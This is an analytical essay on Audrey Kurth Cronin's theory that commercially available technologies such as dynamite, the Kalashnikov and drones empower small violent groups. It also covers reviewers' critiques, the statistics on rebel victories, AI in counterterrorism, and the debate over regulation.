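# Audrey Kurth Cronin on open technological innovation and lethal empowerment

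## Open and closed technological innovation

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of terrorism and security. She uses "open technological innovation" to mean development in which the public can buy, use, share and repurpose new technologies, usually because commerce drives the work. She sets out the idea in *Power to the People* (2020), which traces how accessible technologies have armed terrorists and insurgents since the nineteenth century. Cronin told Marshall Scholars' *The Good Fight* that she came to study terrorism through Russian history and her student years in Britain during the IRA bombings of the 1980s. She advised Congress on terrorism after the attacks of September 11, taught at the National War College and American University, and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2023. As of June 2026, she directed its Institute for Strategy and Technology (Regan, 2026, *Critical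 Crossroads*).

In the book, Cronin asks how and why non-state actors innovate differently from states. (Non-state actors are people or groups outside government, here usually ones that use political violence.) In her reply to reviewers in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), she explains that robust data on terrorism begin around 1970, and that she wondered whether lessons from recent decades would look anomalous over a longer period. She spent ten years collecting data and, with graduate assistants from two universities, compiled two databases, which Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, identifies as a Political Violence Innovation Database and a Terrorist Innovation Database. Her historical argument rests on two technologies, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She chose them for their outsized effect on political violence and not as a sample, so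 they can show how a technology spread but not how often accessible technologies are put to lethal use.

Cronin argues that individuals and small groups can now carry out kinds of violence that once required a state, because companies sell everyone technologies that buyers can adapt and combine. She calls this gain lethal empowerment. In her view, governments that plan with concepts from the nuclear age will keep being surprised, and the earlier history of accessible weapons is a better guide.

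The abstract of *Power to the People* describes the weapons in question as "previously monopolized by the state", a phrase that recalls the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims the sole legitimate use of physical force in a territory. The abstract's phrase is about who holds the weapons, whereas Weber's monopoly is over the right to use force or to license it, so a country full of privately owned guns can still meet his definition.

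### Two kinds of technological revolution

Cronin distinguishes open from closed technological innovation by who has access to the technology. In a closed revolution, social, political or economic forces keep an emerging technology from the public. In an open one, private people and groups can buy it, use it, pass it on and "invent a new purpose" for it. The quoted phrase is from a line of the book that the criminologist Boyd Brown quotes in the Law and colleagues roundtable. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020), an article for the US Army War College's journal, gives the fuller comparison.

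| | Closed innovation | Open innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, through long programmes whose requirements the military sets | Companies in search of larger markets, often building on earlier public research |
| Who has access | Military and scientific elites, behind secrecy, clearances, patents and high cost | Anyone who can buy the product |
| What skill it takes | Specialised expertise | Little, because designers make the products easy to use and to experiment with |
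| How it spreads | Proliferation, which governments track | Diffusion, through ordinary sale, copying and use |
| Who finds new uses | Mainly the developers, who improve known capabilities by increments | Users of every kind, who often combine several technologies |

Cronin's standard examples of closed technologies are nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters, while her open ones are smartphones, small drones, 3D printers and gene-editing kits. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, gives an example of each. In 1986 Afghan mujahideen shot down three Soviet helicopters with Stinger missiles, a product of government weapons development. In Mogadishu in October 1993, Somali clansmen used handheld radios and mobile phones to rally whole neighbourhoods against a US raid, a response the American command had not expected. The Stingers also show that a closed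 technology can reach an armed group, though usually a state has to supply it.

The table's rows on patents and skill need qualifying. Patents are listed among the barriers of closed innovation, but the open inventions Cronin most admires, including dynamite and radio, were patented too. A patent limits who may manufacture a product but does little to limit who may buy it, so it is a weak sign of closure in her sense. Cronin is right that a person can fly a drone by smartphone without knowing how either works, but adapting a product is harder than using it. The political scientist Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the Law and colleagues roundtable, thinks users can get only so far without technical training. She expects armed groups to know enough to exploit the tools, but less than the companies and states that build them.

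The distinction also leads Cronin to prefer the term "multiuse" to "dual use". Officials call a technology "dual use" when it has military and civilian applications, which implies two kinds of user. Her blog post *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* identifies four: professionals, "prosumers" (consumers who work at a near-professional standard), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. A licensing officer can sort military buyers from civilian ones and still miss the hobbyist who buys a legal product in a shop and finds a new use for it.

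Cronin uses "diffusion" rather than "proliferation" to describe how open technologies spread. Governments can try to track nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from one holder to the next, but open technologies spread through a great many ordinary purchases, as telegraphs, railways and cars did. Cronin cites the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* for this idea. Open technologies also spread in clusters, which are sets of technologies that reinforce one another when people combine them. A cluster can include old technologies, as when protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 used shortwave radios alongside their smartphones. The term "proliferation" still applies to nuclear weapons, which continue to proliferate, and Cronin claims that governments now face both problems together.

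Cronin's sharpest contrast is between the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and commercial machine learning. Physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi left universities for the project partly because the government was leading the most advanced work. By 2020, Cronin writes, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company were driving AI research, with a ten-year lead over the Pentagon. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing in 2017, reasoning that the science "has no borders". Cronin also cites worldwide spending of $35.8 billion in 2019, up 44 percent in a year, as a measure of AI research, but the title of the forecast behind that number refers to spending on AI systems, which is a broader category.

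The contrast establishes that funding and initiative had moved from the state to companies, but it is weaker evidence about who has access to the technology. Cronin attributes the companies' lead to computing power, cloud storage and massive data sets, which no hobbyist owns, and she counts technology companies among the forces now centralising power. A company can restrict access to its best work as tightly as a ministry can, which matters a good deal for the AI models built since she wrote.

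### From the 1860s to 1993

Cronin uses the second half of the nineteenth century, when no clear line divided amateur from professional science, as her model for the present. The public could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives from a hardware store or by post, and magazines such as *Scientific American* (1845) and *Popular Science Monthly* (1872) explained new technologies to untrained readers. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, after early experiments in a shed behind his family's house in Stockholm. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic in Bologna and patented it in 1896. The Wright brothers, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, flew in 1903. By Cronin's account, each invention cost less than $1,000. None began in a government programme, and armies later depended on high explosives, radio and aircraft.

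The parallel is good evidence that civilians can produce technologies of great military importance while general staffs focus on other things. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because dynamite was the only one of the three inventions that set off a wave of non-state violence at the time. In Cronin's account, radio and the aeroplane matter because of what states did with them. The US Air Force captain Matthew Ormsbee, reviewing the book for Air University's *Power to the People* page, objects that dynamite and the AK-47 were lethal by nature, so reasoning from them to social media or civilian drones is "a significant leap". His objection is fair for those two cases. Radio and the aeroplane are more like a smartphone, since they were not weapons when their inventors built them, but they give less support to the claim about terrorists.

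The period also included closed innovation, which is how Cronin classifies the battleships that Britain and Germany were racing to build. She argues that historians who focus only on this race miss half of what made the First World War so destructive. The other half, in her account, was the combined effect of commercial developments in steel, machine tools, petroleum and stable explosives, for which the European powers had no military answer.

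The two world wars and then the atomic bomb moved the centre of military innovation into state programmes, and strategists came to see this as the normal direction of history. Cronin describes twentieth-century military innovation as "mainly" closed. The qualifier is needed because one of her examples of open tinkering is hobbyists customising the Apple I and Apple II, which went on sale in 1976 and 1977.

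Cronin dates the shift to open innovation to February 1993, when President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore published a technology plan for economic growth. Research funds and tax incentives shifted from defence towards civilian industry, and companies could build on decades of public research. Google's founders developed their search engine with help from a National Science Foundation grant, and Cronin traces every major component of the smartphone to US government programmes. She calls the policy deliberate and argues that it gave America's competitors and adversaries the same access to advanced technologies as the United States and its allies. In the same decade, American military thinkers made the opposite assumption from commercial policymakers about who would hold the technology, predicting that precision weapons, satellites and networks under US control would take most of the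 guesswork out of war.

### Origin or access

The internet and the Global Positioning System are hard to classify by origin. American taxpayers funded both, the internet through ARPANET, a Defense Department research network, which would place them with closed technologies such as radar. But by 2000 anyone with a modem or a cheap receiver could use them, and they underpinned the open technologies that worry Cronin most.

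Their histories also make 1993 an imprecise date for the opening. It makes sense as the year of an American policy decision, but the opening began earlier, ended later, and happened partly outside the United States. President Ronald Reagan promised civilians the use of GPS in 1983, and the US military continued to degrade the civilian signal until May 2000. The National Science Foundation's backbone network, whose rules restricted commercial traffic, closed in 1995 and left the work to private carriers. The World Wide Web, which brought most of the public online, came from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which placed the software in the public domain in April 1993.

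"Open" is better read as a description of access, which is the reading Cronin's definition supports. In this sense, a technology can be more or less open, and its openness can change over time. Anyone can build a GPS receiver or invent a service that uses the signal, for example, but the US military still runs the satellites. Accounts of the Kalashnikov differ because they describe different periods in its history. Brown and Stiles both report that Cronin regards its development as closed, since the Soviet army at first guarded the rifle closely, while Randall Law, introducing the Law and colleagues roundtable, lists it among weapons that came out of open revolutions.

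If "open" means only that the public can get a technology, it is close to a truism that open technologies reach terrorists. The theory is testable only with a further claim, either that commercial development tends to produce public access, even to technologies with violent uses, or that some accessible technologies lend themselves to violence far more than others. Cronin makes both claims. The record since 1993 gives the first a good deal of support, though the internet and GPS show that a state can decide to open a technology before market forces have had much influence.

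### Neighbouring terms

The business scholar Henry Chesbrough popularised the term "open innovation" in 2003 to describe companies that take in ideas from outside and let other firms develop ideas that began in-house. Cronin cites him when she introduces her distinction, but she is concerned with public access to technology. Two drug companies that share research under a confidentiality agreement practise open innovation in Chesbrough's sense, even though the public gets nothing from it until a product appears. A manufacturer that designs a drone entirely in-house and sells it in supermarkets is open only in Cronin's sense.

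Open-source software is a narrower category still, because its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Law uses "open-source" loosely for all the technologies in the book, but many of them run on code that the maker keeps secret, and this difference affects security. Spindel points out in the Law and colleagues roundtable that drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch. Nobel could not track his customers this way. A product can be open in Cronin's sense while its maker keeps some control over it after the sale, which developers largely give up when they release open-source code.

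Cronin draws more directly on Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen described disruptive innovations, which are products that start out worse than the established ones by the usual measures, but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. They win customers whom the leading firms neglect, then improve until they take the main market. The political scientist Deborah Avant, also writing in the roundtable, notes that the theory of lethal empowerment draws on this idea. Cronin keeps only the first half of it, since a terrorist group's tools need only be "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact", and the group does not have to improve until it replaces an army. Avant worries that low cost, ease of use and many possible uses also make a technology valuable to everybody else, so those features alone are not enough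 to identify the dangerous ones.

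## Which technologies spread to small armed groups, and why

Companies sell a great many products, but armed groups turn very few of them into weapons. With lethal empowerment theory, Cronin tries to identify those few in advance. The theory consists of a list of characteristics and an account of how they help a small group. Hammes gives ten characteristics from the book.

| Characteristic | What it means for a small group |
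|---|---|
| Accessible | Members can get it without a state's help |
| Cheap | The group can pay for it from its own funds |
| Simple to use | Members need little training |
| Transportable | One person or a few people can move it |
| Concealable | They can carry or store it unnoticed |
| Effective | It does enough damage to serve the group's purpose |
| Useful in many contexts | It works in different places and for different tasks |
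| Part of a cluster | Other technologies magnify its effects |
| Symbolically resonant | It carries a meaning beyond the damage it does |
| Open to unexpected uses | Users can find purposes its makers did not plan |

The physicist Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society, quotes a version that also includes "not cutting edge" and "bought off the shelf". Cronin argues that armed groups rarely work with the newest technology. Stiles reports that they buy or steal older technology, or find a new use for it.

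In a passage that Hammes quotes, Cronin writes that these tools "help mobilize individuals, extend their reach", and give small groups new powers of command and control. By reach she means the ability to attack, defend or influence through violence. She does not expect the tools to match a state's best weapons, but a group that can recruit strangers, strike further from home and coordinate its members can do political damage without winning a battle.

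This mechanism fits a smartphone better than it fits either of the weapons Cronin studied. Dynamite did not help anarchists coordinate. The Kalashnikov mattered largely because it matched state weapons. According to Hammes, it gave small units at least parity with government forces in close fights. Both weapons mainly increased groups' destructive power, and the groups mobilised mostly through other technologies.

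### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite because he wanted an industrial blasting explosive that was more powerful than gunpowder and safer than nitroglycerine. It was cheap, selling in Oregon for 36 cents a pound by Cronin's account. Nobel tried to control the market with patents and his own factories around the world, but competitors brought out imitations. Boyd Brown, in his review in Law and colleagues, quotes Cronin as counting as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines depended on.

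Armies took little interest in dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that. The people with the strongest reason to experiment with small bombs were therefore outside government, and officials who had never built such weapons did not expect them. In 1881 the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya (People's Will) killed Tsar Alexander II in what Hammes describes as an early use of dynamite. Irish republicans and anarchists also used it, and Ormsbee reports bombings in 52 countries.

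Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings and improved the tactics. New communications helped, as undersea telegraph cables carried reports of "dynamitings" around the world, the mass-market newspapers of Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst printed the graphic details, and anarchists published their own papers and pamphlets. This combination of explosives and communications is Cronin's clearest historical example of a technology cluster.

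Cronin's evidence includes the locations of 1,291 reported bombings. Hammes writes that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, and he concludes that attacks followed the spread of production. Stiles gives the distance as 200 miles for most of the attacks in Europe.

Those distances are too large to support the conclusion. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, which is more than England, and a 200-mile circle covers more than Italy. Manufacturers also had reason to build near their customers in mining, railways and construction, and the same industrial regions had large cities, bitter strikes, potential recruits for anarchism and newspapers to report a bombing. Bombings could therefore have clustered near factories even if distance made no difference to the bombers. Cronin also notes that the public could order explosives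 by post, which makes it less obvious why distance should matter. A stronger test would compare the share of bombings inside the circles with the share of city-dwellers or strikes inside them, or check whether bombings increased in a district after a factory opened.

The supply of dynamite was also far larger than the amount used in attacks. Americans used 326 million pounds of it in 1923, according to *the blast factory* (2023), a newsletter post about an old *Scientific American* article. Hammes counts 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Access to dynamite made those attacks possible, but it cannot explain why so few buyers became bombers. Terrorism did not depend on dynamite either. Randall Law, in his introduction to the roundtable, regards the violence of the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government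 officials after the American Civil War as the century's largest terrorist campaign. The perpetrators mainly used guns, arson and lynching.

Cronin considers three explosives that, in her judgement, did not spread as dynamite did: guncotton, ballistite and gelignite. These comparisons are useful because a theory of why technologies spread should also explain why some do not. Ballistite is the easiest to explain. Nobel designed it as a more controlled explosive, and it made rapid-fire artillery possible, so it suited armies better than bombers. Guncotton had many factory accidents in its early years, and armies and navies became important customers.

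Dynamite's advantage over gelignite is harder to explain. Nobel developed gelignite in the 1870s as another commercial blasting explosive, so it shared nearly all the characteristics on Cronin's list. The IRA used it in the twentieth century. Dynamite may have had the advantage simply because it came first and its name was already in the newspapers. That would count as symbolic resonance, but a technology usually acquires this only after people have used it, which is too late to help forecast whether it will spread.

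### The Kalashnikov

The Kalashnikov spread differently. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in the late 1940s and guarded it closely, because Joseph Stalin believed it gave his soldiers an advantage. The Soviet Union armed North Korea during the Korean War but did not supply the new rifle. People elsewhere noticed it during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of an insurgent carrying one.

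Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to strengthen alliances. It also had economic value abroad, where the rouble had none, and Cronin calls it "a form of global Soviet currency". Factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany began producing the rifle, and Yugoslavia reverse-engineered its own version. From there, Hammes writes, tens of thousands of rifles reached legal and illegal markets.

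The Kalashnikov's design suited people with little training. Ormsbee notes that the rifle was shorter and lighter than comparable weapons, with interchangeable machine-made parts, and that conscripts quickly learned to take it apart and reassemble it. It also became a symbol. In her reply to the reviewers, Cronin points out that Mozambique and Hezbollah put it on their flags, and Zimbabwe and East Timor put it on their coats of arms. She estimates that it is five to ten times as widely distributed as the next most common family of rifles, the American M-16. Her figure of a quarter of a million deaths a year is less certain because it comes from a 2006 newspaper article.

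Two characteristics on the list fit the rifle poorly, because it is harder to hide than a small bomb and armed groups used it for the purpose its designer intended. Governments were surprised by who used it, including rebels who turned it on regimes that had manufactured it.

Reviewers disagree about whether the rifle is an open or a closed technology. Howes goes furthest, grouping it with dynamite as a cheap technology "developed for peaceful purposes", which is hard to reconcile with her own account of a weapon designed for Soviet soldiers. How the rifle spread matters more than the label. A government developed it in secret, governments then exported, licensed and copied it for their own reasons, and illicit dealers later joined the trade. The case supports Cronin's list of characteristics, but it gives little support to her larger claim that commercially driven innovation arms small groups.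 Of her two main historical cases, only dynamite counts as evidence for that claim.

### Did the rifle help rebels win?

Cronin also connects the Kalashnikov to the outcomes of wars. In a passage that Brown quotes, she cites figures from the Correlates of War project, a data set on wars since 1816, that rebels won 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. She considers the rifle's growing availability an important reason for the increase, though not the only one, and says scholars have overlooked it.

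The numbers almost certainly come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, whose 2001 article *How the Weak Win Wars* used Correlates of War data to study conflicts up to 1998. His 2005 book of the same title also gives 34.9 percent for 1900–1949, but a slightly lower 51.2 percent for 1950–1999. Each period contains 43 wars, so the book's increase is from 15 victories to 22.

He also measured more than rebellion. His "weak actors" are states, coalitions or rebels facing opponents with far greater power, which he calculates from population and armed forces. Ethiopia, which Italy invaded in 1935, is weak in this sense. In the article he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. "Rebels won 55 percent of the time" is therefore a misleading summary, because some of the winners were governments and some had only avoided defeat.

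The timing also does not support the Kalashnikov as an explanation, because weak actors' win rate was already rising before the rifle spread. By the book's figures, they won 11.8 percent of these wars in 1800–1849, 20.5 percent in 1850–1899 and 34.9 percent in 1900–1949. The rate rose by another 16.3 points after 1950, only slightly more than the 14.4-point rise of the previous half-century.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcomes of wars between strong and weak sides to strategy. In his terms, a direct approach tries to destroy or block the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is the systematic abuse of civilians by a stronger power. When both sides took the same approach, the strong won 76 percent of the time. When the approaches differed, as when a conventional army fought guerrillas, the weak won 63 percent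 of the time. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.86 years compared with 2.69, which gave political support in the stronger country time to decline. He argues that after 1945 the major powers prepared for tank warfare, while Mao Zedong's victory in China gave weaker forces a guerrilla model to copy.

Arreguín-Toft names the diffusion of small arms as a rival explanation, but thinks it explains the trend better than it explains why strong powers lose at all. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft (2005) describes the effect of strategy as "independent of regime type and weapons technology". Recent wars roughly illustrate this. In *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (2007), he observes that the Taliban and the Iraqi army both lost quickly when they fought the United States conventionally, but the insurgents who followed in Iraq were much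 harder to defeat. Kalashnikovs were also common in the Taliban and the Iraqi army.

But his own numbers leave much of the rise unexplained. Mismatched wars made up 16.1 percent of the total in 1900–1949 and 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. If weak actors had won 63 percent of those wars and 24 percent of the rest in both periods, the larger share of mismatched wars would have raised their overall success rate by only two to three percentage points. Nationalism, superpower intervention and cheap rifles could explain some of the remaining rise, but the figures offer no specific evidence for rifles.

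Research has not settled how the arms trade and civil conflict are linked. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) calculates that places with civil wars received US$8 billion of the US$31.7 billion in legal small-arms imports outside the United States between 1992 and 2013, but describes the link as "an open question". Countries buy weapons because they are at war, so a correlation between imports and violence is weak evidence of which came first.

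### Harmless products that fit the list

Deborah Avant asked in the roundtable why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov rather than, for example, other small arms, though she called this a quibble. Cronin answered that the book does discuss others, including Colt's revolver and the Remington and Winchester rifles, but that no other firearm has had a comparable effect on political violence. She wanted to learn why these two technologies spread when better ones did not, and she thinks studying the others in equal depth would add little.

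The reply justifies the choice for a history of political violence, but less so for a theory meant to help anticipate the next dangerous technology. Only a comparison with failures can show whether the features the two successes share explain why they succeeded. Cronin discusses the rejected explosives in about two pages and gives each success two chapters.

A bicycle is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable and useful in many settings, but it has never set off a wave of terrorism. Requiring that a technology be easy to conceal would exclude the bicycle but not the kitchen knife, which also has the other five characteristics. Attackers do use knives, but without the worldwide consequences that Cronin attributes to dynamite. Much therefore depends on what the list means by "effective". If it means effective for political violence, the list assumes part of what it is supposed to explain.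 The list also has no weights or minimum score, so a technology that meets seven of the ten characteristics could count for or against the theory.

Cronin's criteria can also miss dangerous uses. Stiles cites the September 11 attacks as one of Cronin's examples of a new use for an existing technology, but an airliner is expensive, hard to fly and impossible to conceal. Newer products may lack symbolic resonance. Jennifer Spindel remarks in the roundtable that a terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people. Either the newer technologies will lack some of dynamite's appeal, or resonance matters less than the historical cases suggest.

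Howes thinks the list applies "very well" to recent digital technology, but she also finds that Cronin does not make a strong case that terrorists can carry out the attacks Cronin fears. The two judgements are compatible because the list is broad enough to cover most consumer electronics, so it cannot be used to predict which products will become weapons. It is more useful for ruling out technologies such as fighter jets and nuclear weapons, which cost too much, require too much skill and are too hard to obtain. Small groups have not acquired either.

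### The tool and the group

Other scholars begin with the group that might adopt a technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. In an article the same year, he applied the theory to suicide bombing, which costs little and needs no rare equipment. Many violent groups still did not adopt it, which a theory based on the tool alone would not explain. Horowitz found that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA, tended to avoid it, while groups with ties to earlier adopters were more likely to adopt it. Organisation may not be the whole explanation, since a group can also reject a tactic that would repel its supporters.

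In a 2001 article on terrorist groups, RAND Corporation researcher Brian Jackson draws on studies of how companies adopt technology. He distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and sell, from tacit knowledge, the skill they acquire through practice. A group can buy a device and still lack the experience to use it well. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney similarly argues that militants can get technical information from online manuals, but that competence in violence comes from practice, preferably alongside someone who already has the skill.

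The history of dynamite gives them some support. In June 1882 British consular dispatches reported that Irish republicans in New York were attending a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn, according to History Ireland, which suggests that using the explosive took some training. Narodnaya Volya had a specialist, the former engineering student Nikolai Kibalchich, and still failed several times to kill the tsar before it succeeded. On the other side, Hammes cites the brothers who killed three people at the 2013 Boston Marathon with bombs they made by following instructions in an al-Qaeda online magazine.

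Cronin can accommodate part of this objection, because a tool that is simple to use requires less tacit knowledge. Designing and manufacturing the Kalashnikov took most of the skill, and a conscript could quickly learn to use it. The explanations differ more clearly over who will adopt a weapon. If the tool matters most, very different groups should adopt it once they can get it, as insurgents, criminal gangs and lone gunmen did with the Kalashnikov. Adoption should be patchier if a group's capacity matters most, and should follow training, organisational habits and personal contacts. Suicide bombing spread in this patchy way, since many groups could get the materials but never tried it.

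## The state monopoly on violence and the case for regulation

Cronin studies accessible weapons because she thinks they are changing the position of the state. In her article for the Army War College, Cronin writes that historians usually describe the past five centuries of Western warfare as a process in which major powers gathered ever more lethal weapons under their own control. She argues that technology no longer supports this pattern. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

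1. Open innovation gives the public access to potentially lethal tools.
2. Some people will use those tools for violence.
3. Their attacks will be cruder than an army's, but can still kill and have wide political effects.
4. The tools have so much commercial value that governments struggle to withhold them.
5. The state's hold on force therefore weakens.

This argument works only if small groups take over some of an army's functions. In her blog post, Cronin writes that individuals can now mobilise people, project power and integrate complex systems, tasks that once took a national army. She also generalises from dynamite to other commercially valuable technologies. In a passage that Brown quotes in the Law and colleagues roundtable, she writes that a new technology is hard to control when it has positive uses and "stands to make many people lots of money".

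The conclusion needs one more premise, because states use new technology too. If the police gain more from smartphones and drones than armed groups do, the public can become more lethal while the state's relative position improves. The library catalogue summary of Cronin's book supplies this premise: states are also concentrating technological power, but their gains lag behind a shift in relative capacity. Much of the argument depends on this comparison, but a history of how non-state actors innovate covers only one side of it.

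### What a weaker hold on force could mean

A weaker state monopoly on violence could mean that more people can kill, that states lose wars or territory, or that citizens stop accepting the state's right to rule. Each can happen without the others, and Cronin's evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Cronin has good evidence that accessible weapons let more people kill. By her account, the wave of violence that began with dynamite killed or injured thousands of civilians and included dozens of assassinations of presidents, prime ministers and monarchs. It is less clear whether newer technologies have had a similar effect. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian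 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The evidence that states lose control is much weaker. Cronin's figures on rebel victories do not isolate the effect of the Kalashnikov, and the dynamite era suggests the opposite. No anarchist group took power by bombing. The Russian state became more repressive after Narodnaya Volya killed Alexander II, whose son gave the authorities emergency powers that they kept renewing until 1917. Cronin herself describes how the Soviet government crushed the Russian anarchists in the 1920s.

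The claim about legitimacy is closest to Weber's definition, and counts of bombings and rifles do not measure legitimacy. A state can keep its legitimacy despite many murders if most people regard the killings as crimes and expect the state to punish them. Better evidence would be citizens turning to militias for protection or refusing to obey the courts. Cronin comes closest to offering such evidence in her reply to the Law and colleagues reviewers, where she points to American groups such as the Boogaloo movement, which wants a second civil war and attracts recruits by redefining what it means to be a soldier. People who join on those terms reject the state's monopoly, but she gives no figures for how many have joined or how many would have done so without social media.

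Cronin also cites the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol as one consequence of the risks her book describes. The crowd disputed the government's legitimacy, and social media helped it gather. However, the sitting president had spent weeks telling his supporters that the election was stolen, so the attack is an awkward example of violence "from below".

### Abusive states and beneficial uses

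Avant makes a broader version of this point in the roundtable. She thinks Cronin sets order against anarchy and assumes that state power is the most likely source of order. She argues that technology also helps states and politicians do harm. Her examples are the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, leaders who spread falsehoods on social media, and targeted killing by drone, which many observers consider a breach of humanitarian law.

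Cronin replies that the book is not meant to assess state action and is not one-sided. It covers the Pennsylvania National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against strikers at Homestead in 1892, the US government's repression of immigrants in the Palmer Raids of 1919, and the Soviet army's killing of insurgents in Hungary in 1956.

This answers the charge that Cronin is naive about governments but does not fully answer the objection to her theory, because a claim about the state's relative power depends on what states do with the same tools. A historian of terrorism can reasonably leave state violence to others, but then the history supports only the narrower conclusion that small groups have become more dangerous in absolute terms.

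Avant's other objection is that regulation could also restrict beneficial uses. The features that suit a technology to armed groups also help climate activists to organise and helped developers to build apps for containing COVID-19, so a rule aimed at those features would affect them too. Cronin writes in the book that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agrees, but asks how to regulate without strangling, especially since Cronin concedes that policymakers lack technical skill. Avant also warns that people may break rules they consider illegitimate, and gives the example of Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets. In her reply, Cronin defends the need for regulation but says little about how to design it.

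### Artificial intelligence and the state's side of the balance

Byman and Subrahmanian supply some of the missing evidence about states. They describe terrorism and counterterrorism as a cycle of adaptation. When the Provisional IRA used improvised bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. According to the CSIS brief, AI is likely to intensify this cycle. Software can already transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score, and it can follow vehicles in drone and satellite images. Analysts can also use it to find suspicious purchases or connect scattered records.

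Because terrorism is rare, even an accurate system for identifying plotters will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning attacks, and a system classifies plotters and everyone else correctly 99 percent of the time. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 other people. Byman and Subrahmanian worry that officials will defer to such systems even when the evidence is weak, and that surveillance built for counterterrorism could become a means of political control. They do not measure whether states or terrorists gain more from AI, so Cronin's premise about relative capacity remains open, but they do show that she cannot take it for granted.

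The political scientist Stephen Sims expects a greater upheaval. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Sims (2026) argues that distance from the border used to protect a country's bases and infrastructure, and that AI-guided drones remove much of this protection. His main examples are from June 2025, when Israel used drones launched inside Iran to attack Iranian air defences, and Ukraine struck bombers deep in Russia. He says a state's legitimacy depends partly on keeping its people safe. If cheap weapons make that impossible, weak states could survive in name only, while warlords or companies provide security, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large parts of North America for Britain.

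Both of Sims's main examples are state operations, backed by state intelligence services and planning. They show that a government can use cheap drones to reach far inside another country, but not that a small group could do the same. The effect on a government's legitimacy is also uncertain, since people often rally to their government when foreigners attack it. Sims presents the essay as a thought experiment and acknowledges that none of it may happen.

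Sims does not expect every state to weaken. He predicts that stronger ones will monitor civilians, harden borders and grow into what he calls an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's image of an all-powerful sovereign. Their monopoly on force would tighten. Sims and the CSIS brief differ on how far AI will empower small groups, but both treat an AI surveillance state as a serious danger.

### Cronin's middle way

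In the Law and colleagues roundtable, Cronin calls for a middle way between the repression of authoritarian states and what she regards as America's laissez-faire approach. Stiles summarises the main proposals of her book: inventors and companies should understand the risks of their products and explain them to the public and policymakers, lawmakers should set strict guidelines for industry, and governments should teach citizens to recognise manipulation online. In her Army War College article, Cronin adds security standards for internet-connected devices, stronger privacy rules, legal rights over personal data and measures against the wholesale hacking of databases. Hammes explains that profit drives these technologies to spread, so a government can influence companies by putting some of that profit at risk.

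Most of these measures protect possible victims, and few keep tools from attackers. Stiles recounts a 2015 demonstration from the book in which two security specialists remotely disabled the accelerator of a journalist's car, with the journalist's consent. Device standards address that kind of weakness, and data protection can make it harder to profile and target people. But an attacker can still use a drone with excellent cybersecurity to carry a bomb. The proposals therefore fit hacking and online manipulation better than dynamite and rifles.

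Cronin's concern for privacy can also conflict with efforts to police misuse. She describes a "new feudalism" in which companies keep control of the software in products they have sold and use it to collect data on the buyers. That control could also let a manufacturer detect misuse or switch a product off. Stronger data rights would protect ordinary owners but could leave investigators with less evidence.

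### What explosives laws achieved

Hammes cites the history of dynamite in support of regulation. He writes that regulation reduced bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but that the United States failed to regulate dynamite and bombings continued there until the country dealt with their social causes. The laws themselves complicate this comparison.

The UK Parliament's *Explosive Substances Act 1883* became law on 10 April, during an Irish republican bombing campaign. An 1875 act already regulated the explosives trade, and the new one was a criminal law. It set a maximum sentence of life for causing a dangerous explosion, whether or not anyone was hurt, and also covered people who supplied money, premises or materials. Under its most unusual provision, anyone who held explosives in suspicious circumstances faced up to fourteen years in prison unless they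 could show a lawful purpose. A quarry owner could do this easily, so the law put pressure on bombers without stopping the trade.

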